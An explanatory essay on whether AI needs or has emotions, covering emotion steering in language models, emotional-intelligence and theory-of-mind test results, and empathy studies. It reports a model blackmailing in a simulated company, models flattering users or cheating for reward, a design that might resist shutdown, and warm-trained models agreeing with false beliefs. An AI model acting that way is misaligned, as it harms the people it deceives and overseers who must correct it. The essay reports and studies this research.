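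Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, also trace emotions to competition among motives. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or a person imagines that it has, the effect can disrupt what she is doing to serve other motives. For example, a woman writing a report learns that her son hasn't arrived at school. She may try to keep writing, but she rereads the same line because her wish to protect him keeps interrupting her. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group both accounts with theories in which emotions arise when goals conflict or are interrupted.

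None of this obviously requires feeling. Simon lists feelings and bodily arousal as separate effects of an interruption, and largely leaves both aside. Ordinary computers also have interrupts. When someone presses a key, the processor may pause one program to handle the keypress, and few people would say the processor feels anything.

Someone could reply that a keyboard interrupt is far too simple to count. Perhaps a machine whose attention, memory and plans all changed as a frightened person's do would really feel fear. Functionalists, who think mental states are defined by what they do, could accept this. But it wouldn't support the argument that machines can't be brilliant because they have no emotions. Either a machine can reorder its priorities without feeling anything, so good decisions don't require feeling, or feeling comes with that ability, so a machine that had it would also have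 feelings. Neither possibility prevents engineers from building a machine that decides well.

AI systems need more of this control when they work longer and on more goals. A chatbot answering one message has little to interrupt, but an agent that works for hours on several goals must detect when a new fact makes its current task pointless or dangerous.

### Emotion-related patterns in language models

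In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. The representations tracked how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation was, and they helped to predict when the model would flatter a user or cheat to earn a reward. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes and criticises the work.

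According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the researchers obtained each pattern from stories Claude wrote about a particular human emotion. An earlier experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, illustrates how such methods work. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotional words, then told the model to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. At each step of processing text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Wang and colleagues recorded these numbers and subtracted their average across the six emotions, which removed most of what the responses had in common, such as the event itself. For example, if one number averaged 5 for anger and 2 across all six emotions, the anger pattern would include +3 for that number.

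The researchers then removed the instruction and added a pattern directly to the model's internal state, a technique called steering. When responding to events that they hadn't used to find the patterns, the model expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time. Adjusting the components that produced the emotion raised this to 99.65%. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response had succeeded, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

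Wang and Zhang's team found something inside language models that distinguishes angry writing from sad writing. They conclude that emotions in these models are more than surface reflections of training data, but the experiment shows only that the models make this distinction internally, as any model that can write angrily on request must. An actor's knowledge of how to play an angry man would pass a similar test.

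The Anthropic experiment went further because steering also changed the model's behavior. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the reverse. The researchers call these states functional emotions but, as Goldenberg and Gross explain, don't claim that Claude feels anything and leave aside whether it is conscious.

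Other researchers have tried to build something closer to a somatic marker. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), a very small model chose between a blue path where earlier travellers had been harmed and a red path where they had arrived safely. The model initially had a strong preference for blue. The researchers fed an emotion pattern back into it as a kind of memory, but below a certain strength, the model still preferred blue. The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't show that models form their own markers, because the researchers supplied this one.

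Steering is also imprecise. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model steered towards joy stayed fluent, but the same model steered towards anger produced garbled profanity. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering a Qwen model also activated Chinese words. An "anger" pattern may therefore include much besides anger.

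### Are these patterns emotions?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* argues that the Anthropic method can't separate an emotion from the situation it usually occurs in. A desperate character in a story is usually in a desperate situation, such as being trapped, so the "desperate" pattern might represent having no good options left. That could lead a model to blackmail without anything like the emotion. This is a serious objection to the label, but it matters less for whether AI can make good decisions, because a state that represents a lack of options and changes what the system does next is already part of what Simon was looking for.

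Goldenberg and Gross object that the patterns do only part of what emotions do. They think emotions interpret a situation and then reorganize how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly does the interpreting, but they see no sign of the reorganization, since the model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations whatever its emotional state. They also find the patterns suspiciously consistent, because brain imaging has not found a distinct, reliable signature for each human emotion.

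The point about fixed calculations is less decisive than it sounds, because a person's brain isn't rewired in the second it takes to become frightened either. The weight a language model gives to earlier words as it processes each new one depends on its internal state, so an emotion pattern could in principle narrow its attention. Researchers could measure whether this happens and whether the effect lasts through a long task. Until they do, Goldenberg and Gross are right that the evidence doesn't show emotion patterns doing in a model what fear does in a person. They don't rule out emotions in machines. They point out that a threatened crowd can show collective fear without having a single body, and they would accept that a language model has emotions if it showed the same lasting reorganization.

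Damasio doesn't rule out feeling machines either. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, which he wrote with Kingson Man in 2019, proposes giving intelligent machines an overriding goal of preserving themselves. This would make them more like living things, whose goals ultimately depend on staying alive. Staying alive requires homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions such as temperature within safe limits. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, feelings in this account signal that something needs repair, so a machine that can't be harmed has no use for them. The proposal relies on soft robotics, which could provide materials for a vulnerable body, and on machine learning, which could help the robot interpret its own condition. For example, a robot with a skin that tears might learn to handle broken glass carefully for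 its own sake.

This design proposal doesn't show that such a robot would feel anything, and one drawback is that a machine that protects itself may resist being switched off. But it means that the scientist most associated with the claim that good decisions need emotion thinks engineers might be able to give machines feelings.

### What survives of the argument

The argument that AI can't surpass people because it has no emotions fails. If emotion means a feeling or a bodily reaction, nobody has shown that every good decision-maker needs it, and language models have beaten people at the game that made the argument famous. If it means a functional emotion, it is much more plausible that good decisions require it, but then it is unclear whether AI lacks it. Whether AI feels anything is still an open question, and answering it wouldn't settle how well AI can reason.

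An AI that couldn't reorder its priorities might solve extremely hard mathematics problems and still be a poor choice to run a hospital ward, where the most important task can change in seconds. Anyone who predicts that AI will surpass people at most work should ask how well it handles changing priorities. Researchers can test this without settling what the system feels.

An AI could pass and still lack emotional intelligence and empathy. The interruptions Simon described protect an agent's own goals, and they may make it treat others worse, as Claude did when researchers strengthened its "desperate" pattern. Recognizing another person's fear is a different skill that can be tested directly.

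## How well does AI do on written tests of emotional and social understanding?

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five emotional intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

The six were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. Their average scores ranged from 76% for Gemini to 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better. A separate study, *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), found that GPT-4o also exceeded typical human scores on one of the five tests.

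### What the tests ask

| Test | The test-taker chooses | Six models | People, original studies | People, newer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | the emotion that a situation most likely causes | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| GEMOK-Blends | the two emotions that best fit a longer story | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| STEM | the most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
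| GECo Regulation | two thoughts in response to one's own upset at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | what to do about an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The following is an invented question in the style of the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU). Nadia has waited a week for a scan result. Her doctor phones to say the lump is harmless. Is she most likely to feel pride, relief, hope, joy or guilt?

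The STEU's answers come from appraisal theory, which explains each emotion by the judgements behind it. Pride requires a good outcome that Nadia brought about herself, guilt requires a bad one, and hope requires an outcome that is still uncertain. Joy fits the arrival of something she wanted, while relief fits the removal of something she feared, so the correct answer is relief. Nadia might easily feel joy as well, but choosing joy earns no point.

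The other tests use different tasks. GEMOK-Blends uses paragraph-long descriptions of people's bodily and behavioural signs. In one, a concertgoer's heart speeds up and she closes her eyes when the singer appears. In one GECo Management question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The five options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him the meeting can't wait.

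The answer options in GECo Management represent five ways of handling conflict, such as accommodating the other person, compromising or competing, and each is correct in four of the 20 questions. A model that always accommodated the other person would therefore score only 20%. To reach 75%, the models had to distinguish situations that call for giving way from those that call for standing firm.

### Were the people a fair comparison?

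The 56% comes from the tests' original validation studies, although the University of Geneva's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, says people took the tests "in parallel" with the models. The validation studies used Australian undergraduates for the STEU and STEM, paid online workers for GEMOK-Blends, and students and staff at a university for the two GECo tests.

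Schlegel and colleagues also recruited 467 British and American adults for the second part of their project, who averaged 62% on the original tests. Compared with this group, the models' lead is 19 percentage points instead of 25. The biggest change is on the STEM, where the newer sample scored 69%. That comparison is rough because the adults took a short version and the models took the full one. The researchers also excluded people who rushed or scored extremely low, which would have raised the averages a little.

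The models scored higher than the average person, but many people did just as well. On GEMOK-Blends, the models' average score was one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six did at least that well. None of the studies recruited people for their emotional skill, so the results don't show how the models compare with a good nurse or therapist.

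A subtler problem is that people taking the two GECo tests report what they *would* think or do, whereas Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. A man who knows that brooding over his boss's criticism won't help, but honestly reports that he would brood, loses points for a habit rather than a lack of knowledge.

This may explain some low human scores. In GECo Regulation, test-takers choose two of four thoughts and get half a point for each helpful one, so random guessing earns 50% on average, and people scored only 56% and 54%. It seems more likely that they were admitting to self-blame and resentment than that they could hardly tell helpful thoughts from harmful ones. In the original comparison, the models' lead was also largest on the two GECo tests (30 points each) and smallest on the two tests of understanding (18 points each). Part of the headline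 gap may therefore come from comparing what models know with what people do.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

The questions for the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online, so they may be in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. The researchers hid the most informative word in each statement and asked 21 models to supply it. The models supplied the right word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. GPT-5 also identified almost perfectly how each answer counted towards the final score, and could choose answers to reach a score the researchers had set.

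Han and colleagues' results make it unsafe to assume that a well-known psychological test is new to a language model. However, they didn't examine tests of emotional intelligence, and a model can guess some missing words without having memorised the statement.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though. The models got their highest score on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are copyrighted, although copyrighted questions can still end up in training data. On the STEU and STEM, whose questions anyone can download, they got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. They also tended to do worse on the questions that people found hard, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 questions.

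A cleaner check would use unpublished questions. The revised MSCEIT could be a better candidate than tests anyone can download, because Mayer and colleagues withhold its data to keep it secure.

### Questions written by ChatGPT

The second part of the Geneva and Bern study also offers evidence about memorisation, because a model that had only memorised the old questions would struggle to write good new ones. The researchers told ChatGPT-4 which of its answers had been wrong, then asked it to write new questions for each test and give the correct answers. They adjusted their instructions until the questions had the right format, and ended up with 105 new scenarios.

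A separate group of 434 people compared the new scenarios with the originals and rated only 12% of the new ones as very similar to any original (5 or more on a seven-point scale). The 467 adults then each took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it, without knowing that an AI had written anything. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, and rated the two about equally clear and realistic.

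The averages were equal, but scores on some individual tests differed widely between the two versions. On the STEM, people's scores rose from 69% on the original to 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was too easy to separate stronger from weaker test-takers. On GEMOK-Blends, scores fell from 68% to 47%, and for several questions hardly anyone chose the answer ChatGPT had marked as correct. Those questions may be hard, or ChatGPT may have marked the wrong answer.

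The new STEU questions also had little in common with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a test's questions rank the same people, was 0.11. The original short version reached 0.41, also well below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can write a first batch of questions but can't replace testing them on people. The experiment is good evidence that the model can produce varied, believable emotional situations, but weaker evidence that it knows the right answers, since its questions worked best where the answers were obvious.

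### What the options and the answer key give away

The press release includes a sample question about Michael, whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being congratulated for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague or steal an idea back. Talking to the superior is the best answer, and it takes little insight to rule out the other three. In a real office, Michael would have no list of options. He would have to think of going to his superior, decide what to say, and consider options the question leaves out, such as talking privately with the colleague first.

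This objection applies to people too, since they chose from the same options, so it affects what the score implies more than who scored higher. In an earlier study that Schlegel and colleagues cite, Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 no options to choose from. They asked it to write about how the characters in short scenarios would feel, and it scored above the human average. It was still responding to tidy descriptions, though. In Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), the commentators call chatbots "superb test-takers" that are often inept in real conversations, especially with people who have psychiatric symptoms.

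Another problem is that a model could beat the average person just by knowing the most popular answer. Suppose ten people take a ten-question test. Each gets six questions right, but their mistakes are spread evenly, so six people get each question right. Each person scores 60%, while a machine that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%. The security specialist Taimur Ijlal similarly said in Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us* that the AI "gave the statistically expected answer more often". Researchers could test this by comparing a model's score with the score of the crowd's most popular answers, instead of with the average person's score.

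Knowing how people usually react is still useful, and a doctor meeting a patient for the first time relies on it heavily. It fails when someone reacts differently, like a woman who is pleased to have lost a job she hated, and tests with one correct answer per question rarely include such cases.

The answer key can also be wrong, or at least too strict. In one STEU question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion. The correct answer is joy, but pride is also an option, and a man who had worked hard for several years might reasonably feel it. According to *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), when Dalal and colleagues gave the STEU to language models, some answers marked wrong were reasonable. The same paper objects that the test reflects Western norms about showing emotion. A model that has learned mainly from Western text may therefore have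 an advantage that it would lose elsewhere.

### Do irrelevant details change the answers?

The question about Kevin comes from *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on the STEU, with and without a user profile like those a chatbot might store in its memory. The profiles described users who were either wealthy and well connected or facing money trouble and other barriers. The questions concern strangers such as Kevin, so the user's circumstances shouldn't affect the answers. The researchers removed nine questions that some human reviewers thought might depend on a person's background.

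The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, and nearly all of those scores fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the profile described a privileged user and 77% when it described a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B scored 85%, 65% and 62% under the same conditions. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning of some models and found that most gave too much weight to details about the user.

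A person who knew the answer to a question about Kevin would be unlikely to forget it after learning that the questioner was rich. The drop suggests that a model's score on a test without user profiles overstates how reliably it will apply the same knowledge in a product that stores information about its users. However, DeepSeek-V3 lost only about a point, and two small models improved when Fang and colleagues trained them to ignore irrelevant profiles, although they became slightly worse at following instructions.

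### Theory of mind

Understanding what someone feels often depends on knowing what she believes. A woman may feel hurt because she believes her husband has forgotten her birthday, when he is actually planning a surprise party. Psychologists test this part of theory of mind with false-belief tasks, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is out, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The child taking the test must say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he returns. To answer correctly, she must rely on what Maxi believes rather than on what she knows.

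Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 new false-belief tasks, written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tests and compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but did worse at noticing a faux pas, when a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4's tendency to avoid committing to a conclusion.

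Tomer Ullman had already cast doubt on such successes in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often solved the original version, but in the altered one it still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate. It seemed to be following the pattern of a familiar story.

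One defence is that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may have misunderstood transparency rather than belief. This defence is weaker for current models, which also learn from images.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the format still disrupt their performance. Models that correctly state what someone believes don't always take that belief into account when they act. For example, an assistant might explain that a guest doesn't know about a surprise party, then mention the party in a message to her.

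Some evidence suggests that models do more than match patterns. The same overview describes how Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small models. From the models' internal activity, they could work out both where the object really was and where the character thought it was. The models therefore distinguished the two in some form, although a model can contain information without using it to answer.

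### A harder test of who knows what

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, avoided familiar stories by inventing a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a chef and the other a carpenter, with the words "recipe", "saw", "board" and "time".

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "board", which suits both.
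- If only the chef knows the other's profession, and both players are aware of this, they should choose "saw". The carpenter has no reason to think of cooking, so the chef must give up "recipe".
- If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect them to choose "time", which has nothing to do with either.

Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 14 models in 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When one player had more information than the other, most other models did so in only 20 to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner hadn't been told. When neither player had been told the other's profession, nearly all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless its instructions said to consider what information the other player had.

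These results need some caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, which may have helped it play. It also classified the models' reasoning, though a program could check their choices. Most of the weaker models were small, so the comparison provides little evidence about other leading systems. The expected answer in the third situation is also debatable, because a chef who noticed "saw" on the list might guess that the other player worked with wood and sensibly choose "board".

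Still, the first two results matter for the question of altered stories, because the game's format was new and a model couldn't do well in the second situation by remembering Maxi and his chocolate. At least one recent model can use what another player doesn't know, while many smaller ones can't. But Gemini needed a hint in the third situation, which suggests that even a strong model may not always use this skill when it should.

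### Which parts of emotional intelligence do written tests reach?

These tests cover understanding emotions better than they cover the other three branches of emotional intelligence. The STEU and GEMOK-Blends require the reasoning about causes and mixtures of feelings that belongs to this branch, and models do it better than the average person when the problems are set out clearly in writing.

The tests measure only part of the ability to manage emotions. The STEM and GECo Management measure whether a test-taker knows what would help an upset person, but not whether it could carry out the plan, find the words or notice that the plan was failing. In GECo Regulation, test-takers report how they would handle their own irritation, but a model can identify the helpful thoughts without feeling irritated. None of the tests covers using moods to help thinking.

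None of the tests measures feeling or concern either. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article about their study, Schlegel and her co-authors claim only that the models appear capable of cognitive empathy. They add that current systems may still be unable to share people's feelings, and that it is unclear how the models would perform in real conversations, which are messier.

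Written tests also don't measure how well someone perceives emotions in faces, voices and bodies, because the writer has already put the evidence into words. A person's score still gives some indication of this skill. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* cites a correlation of 0.5 between the STEU and a test of recognising emotions. But that figure is for people, and a language model can learn what sadness is from novels without learning what it looks like.

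In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) used recordings to test perception separately. People recognised 77% of emotions from gestures, while the best of three Gemini models managed 71%. From tone of voice, people scored 45% and the same model 47%, which is no real difference. These were Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, so newer ones may do better.

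The averages don't show the models' bias towards pleasant emotions. The best model recognised more positive gestures than people did (85% against 76%) but fewer negative ones (59% against 77%). All three models often mistook sadness for disgust, and none ever recognised the gestures for "hurt".

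## Does AI respond well to emotion in conversation?

When raters compare written replies without knowing who wrote them, they usually judge AI's replies to be more empathic than those of doctors or counsellors. AI is less good at working out what a particular person wants to hear. In a 2026 test based on real conversations, the best model predicted which of two replies someone preferred only 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

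In the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, models chose from a list of responses, but in a conversation a model has to work out what someone wants and write its own reply.

### Recognising a feeling and finding the words

FACET, the test by Lv and colleagues mentioned earlier, has 480 questions, each in Chinese and English. In 300 of them, the model chooses from fixed answers, for example to name an emotion from a list of 62, pick a tactful response or judge how serious a suicide risk is. In the other 180, it writes a reply to someone who is upset, and a judge compares that reply with another model's. The table shows five of the nine models.

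| Model | Fixed answers, Chinese | Fixed answers, English | Dialogue rank, Chinese | Dialogue rank, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 9th | 8th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 3rd | 7th |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1st | 5th |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 2nd | 1st |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 6th | 9th |

Kimi K2 was clearly worse than GPT-5 at recognising and reasoning about emotions, but the judge strongly preferred its replies. Qwen3 did poorly at both recognition and conversation in English, so being bad at recognition doesn't make a model better at conversation. The two abilities aren't closely related.

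One dialogue question illustrates the judge's criteria. A woman has taken the day off for her wedding anniversary and made a candlelit dinner. Her husband comes home at ten without a present. She smiles through the meal but is deeply hurt, because only last week he reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao asked whether she had felt something stuck in her chest as she forced that smile, and remarked that her husband could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

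Doubao's reply is probably the better one to receive that night. It picks out the detail that made the evening painful, whereas "you must be feeling sad" would fit almost any disappointment. But Doubao also sides with her after hearing one account of the marriage, and its sympathy wouldn't help her decide what to say at breakfast. GPT-5 is better at helping with that. In English, it came second of the nine at suggesting ways to cope with a feeling, but last at matching the user's tone and at sounding natural.

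Models had more trouble identifying feelings that people hid than feelings they expressed openly. The best scores in English were 38.3% for hidden feelings and 60.3% for open ones. In one question, Mary discovers that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he brushes her off, she remarks on how happily he and his ex are chatting and asks if he would like her to keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In similar cases, models often mistook restrained defiance for hurt.

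The low scores partly reflect strict marking. The list of 62 emotions includes dissatisfaction, annoyance, irritability and frustration, and a model got no credit for choosing an emotion close to the right one. The psychologists also selected the list for its relevance to Chinese, which may explain some of the drop in English. The results compare only models, so they don't show how many people would have given the expected answer about Mary.

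### What the dialogue rankings mean

Lv and colleagues ranked the written replies with a version of Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each match compares two models' replies to the same message. All models start with the same number of points, and the winner of each match takes points from the loser, with more points for an unexpected win. In the standard system, model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), where a and b are their ratings.

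In Chinese, Kimi K2 had 1,214 points and GPT-5 had 825, so the formula gives GPT-5 about a 10% chance of winning a comparison between them. It actually won 11.5% of those that didn't end in a draw. (The FACET version also adjusted the ratings by more when the judge saw a bigger difference.)

Elo ratings depend on who else is competing. If all nine models became far more comforting, each would still beat the others about as often, so the ratings would stay the same. To compare AI with people, the researchers would have had to include some people in the ranking, perhaps a therapist and an ordinary family member.

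The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models being tested. The researchers hid the models' names, and Gemini finished third in Chinese and seventh in English, so the judging doesn't seem to have favoured it much. They chose Gemini mainly because its judgments of which replies sounded natural matched those of three human experts more often than other candidate judges' did. The agreement was still moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also instructed the judge to penalise long replies, and they tested only one reply from each model to each message.

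### Predicting what a real person wants

Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, avoided invented messages and asked people about their own conversations. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with language models, on topics such as friends, money and politics. The procedure had five steps:

1. The participant rated her mood, received a random topic and chatted with an undisclosed model for at least five exchanges.
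2. Afterwards, she went through the model's replies one by one, recording what each had done and what she would have preferred.
3. The model used those preferences to write an alternative to each reply, and the participant wrote her own ideal version.
4. She compared the three versions in pairs and chose the better one each time.
5. One of the 11 models under test then read the conversation up to that point and tried to predict her ranking.

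Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 64.6%. Five of the models' rankings were negatively correlated with people's on average, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. GPT-5.4 scored −0.135, Qwen 2.5 72B −0.127 and Grok 4 −0.125. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored so close to zero that their rankings were effectively unrelated to people's. A negative score suggests that a model consistently favours something that people don't. That may be its own style, since all but one of the models favoured their own drafts over the versions that participants had written.

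Participants probably preferred the ideal reply they had just written to the other two, so a model could do well by spotting which reply a human wrote. The task is also hard for people. In a small pilot, three people tried to predict participants' choices in seven of the conversations. The best got 72.2% right, better than any model, and the worst got 50%, the same as guessing.

Success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. Opus 4.7 led at predicting preferences but came last at answering yes-or-no questions about how the participant wanted the model to behave. Mistral Large came first on those questions. All 11 models were worse at following the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for near misses, the average score was 0.20 for those participants and 0.31 for the others. Only five participants had a diagnosis,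 so the gap might come from one or two who describe their feelings unusually. If it held generally, it would be worrying, because people with anxiety or depression may be especially likely to seek support from a chatbot.

All the participants were native English speakers in the United States, and some contributed many more conversations than others. Most of the researchers work for Pareto and Thoughtful, two companies that could benefit if AI developers adopt their benchmark. Pareto's annotators also took part in the conversations. The researchers have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

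### Blind comparisons with people

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how AI compares with humans. Most of that evidence comes from health care, where researchers can compare a professional's answer to a real patient's question with a chatbot's.

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that doctors had answered for strangers on an online forum and asked ChatGPT the same questions. Clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

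In four later experiments with 556 participants, Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI's supportive messages as more compassionate than those from expert human counsellors, even when they knew which messages came from AI. The participants were judging messages written to someone else, so the experiments measured how compassionate the messages seemed to outside observers.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. AI was rated more empathetic in 13 of them, and human dermatologists were rated more empathetic in the other two. The reviewers could combine data from 13 of the 15 studies, and the average gap in empathy ratings was 0.87 standard deviations in favour of ChatGPT, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatGPT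 reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

The newer review by Richter and colleagues, from July 2026, combined four studies and found a similar figure of 1.02 standard deviations. This isn't independent confirmation, because six of the review's ten studies also appear in the earlier review. Its search ended in March 2025, so it doesn't include the latest models.

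The studies behind the average also differed widely. All but one measured empathy with an improvised scale, often a single question. In the exception, more than 1,000 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers from ChatGPT and from neurologists, using a validated questionnaire on listening, understanding and shared decisions. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50, a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations. The advantage may therefore be smaller when empathy is measured more carefully, though one study isn't enough to show this.

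### Why written replies favour AI

The comparisons give AI several advantages, including length. In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. If a doctor uses 52 words to tell a frightened man that he doesn't need to go to hospital, there is little room to say that his fear makes sense. When researchers in another study asked ChatGPT for brief replies, its lead over plastic surgeons and their colleagues was no longer statistically significant. That study was small, so the lead may have shrunk without disappearing.

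Time matters too. The doctors on the forum were volunteers answering strangers, and they probably didn't expect anyone to grade their bedside manner. ChatGPT can write a kind opening sentence in seconds and never gets tired. This is a real advantage for patients, who otherwise get whatever reply a busy doctor has time to write. But the comparison shows that doctors often write curt messages, not that they are unable to respond well.

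A single written exchange also removes much of what a good doctor does. She can't see the patient's face, hear him hesitate or remember that his brother died of the same disease. Professionals answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. Observers rated the answers in all 15, so nobody asked the people who had written the questions whether they felt understood.

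These differences largely explain why the blind comparisons and the two benchmarks produce different results. FACET compares models with one another and penalises long replies, while the health care studies mostly compare a long model reply with a short human one. A model can therefore lose to eight other models and still beat a hurried doctor. AttuneBench measures one person's preference at one moment, whereas an observer judges whether a reply sounds caring in general. "That must be so frightening" sounds caring to nearly everyone, even people who would rather hear the odds if they were the patient.

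AI is already good at writing replies that most people recognise as empathic, often better than professionals working under ordinary conditions. The evidence that it can tailor a reply to the individual is much weaker, although people are far from perfect at this too.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A reply can sound more caring but be less useful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and tested whether their answers were still accurate. This is the peer-reviewed version of a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), so the two count as one piece of evidence.

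The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. They told it to validate the user's feelings, use an inclusive "we" and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping every fact the same. They then trained models on the rewritten replies and tested those models with questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warmer models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. The increases given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, are well above this average. The original models' error rates ran from 4% to 35%, so seven extra mistakes per hundred questions is substantial.

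The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Agreeing with users' mistakes is called sycophancy. In the paper's illustration, a user says that he has been feeling down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry and tells him he's right. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives a more dangerous example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an interesting response.

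Retraining alone can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models stayed about as accurate as before, and one improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A developer who relied on such tests might miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

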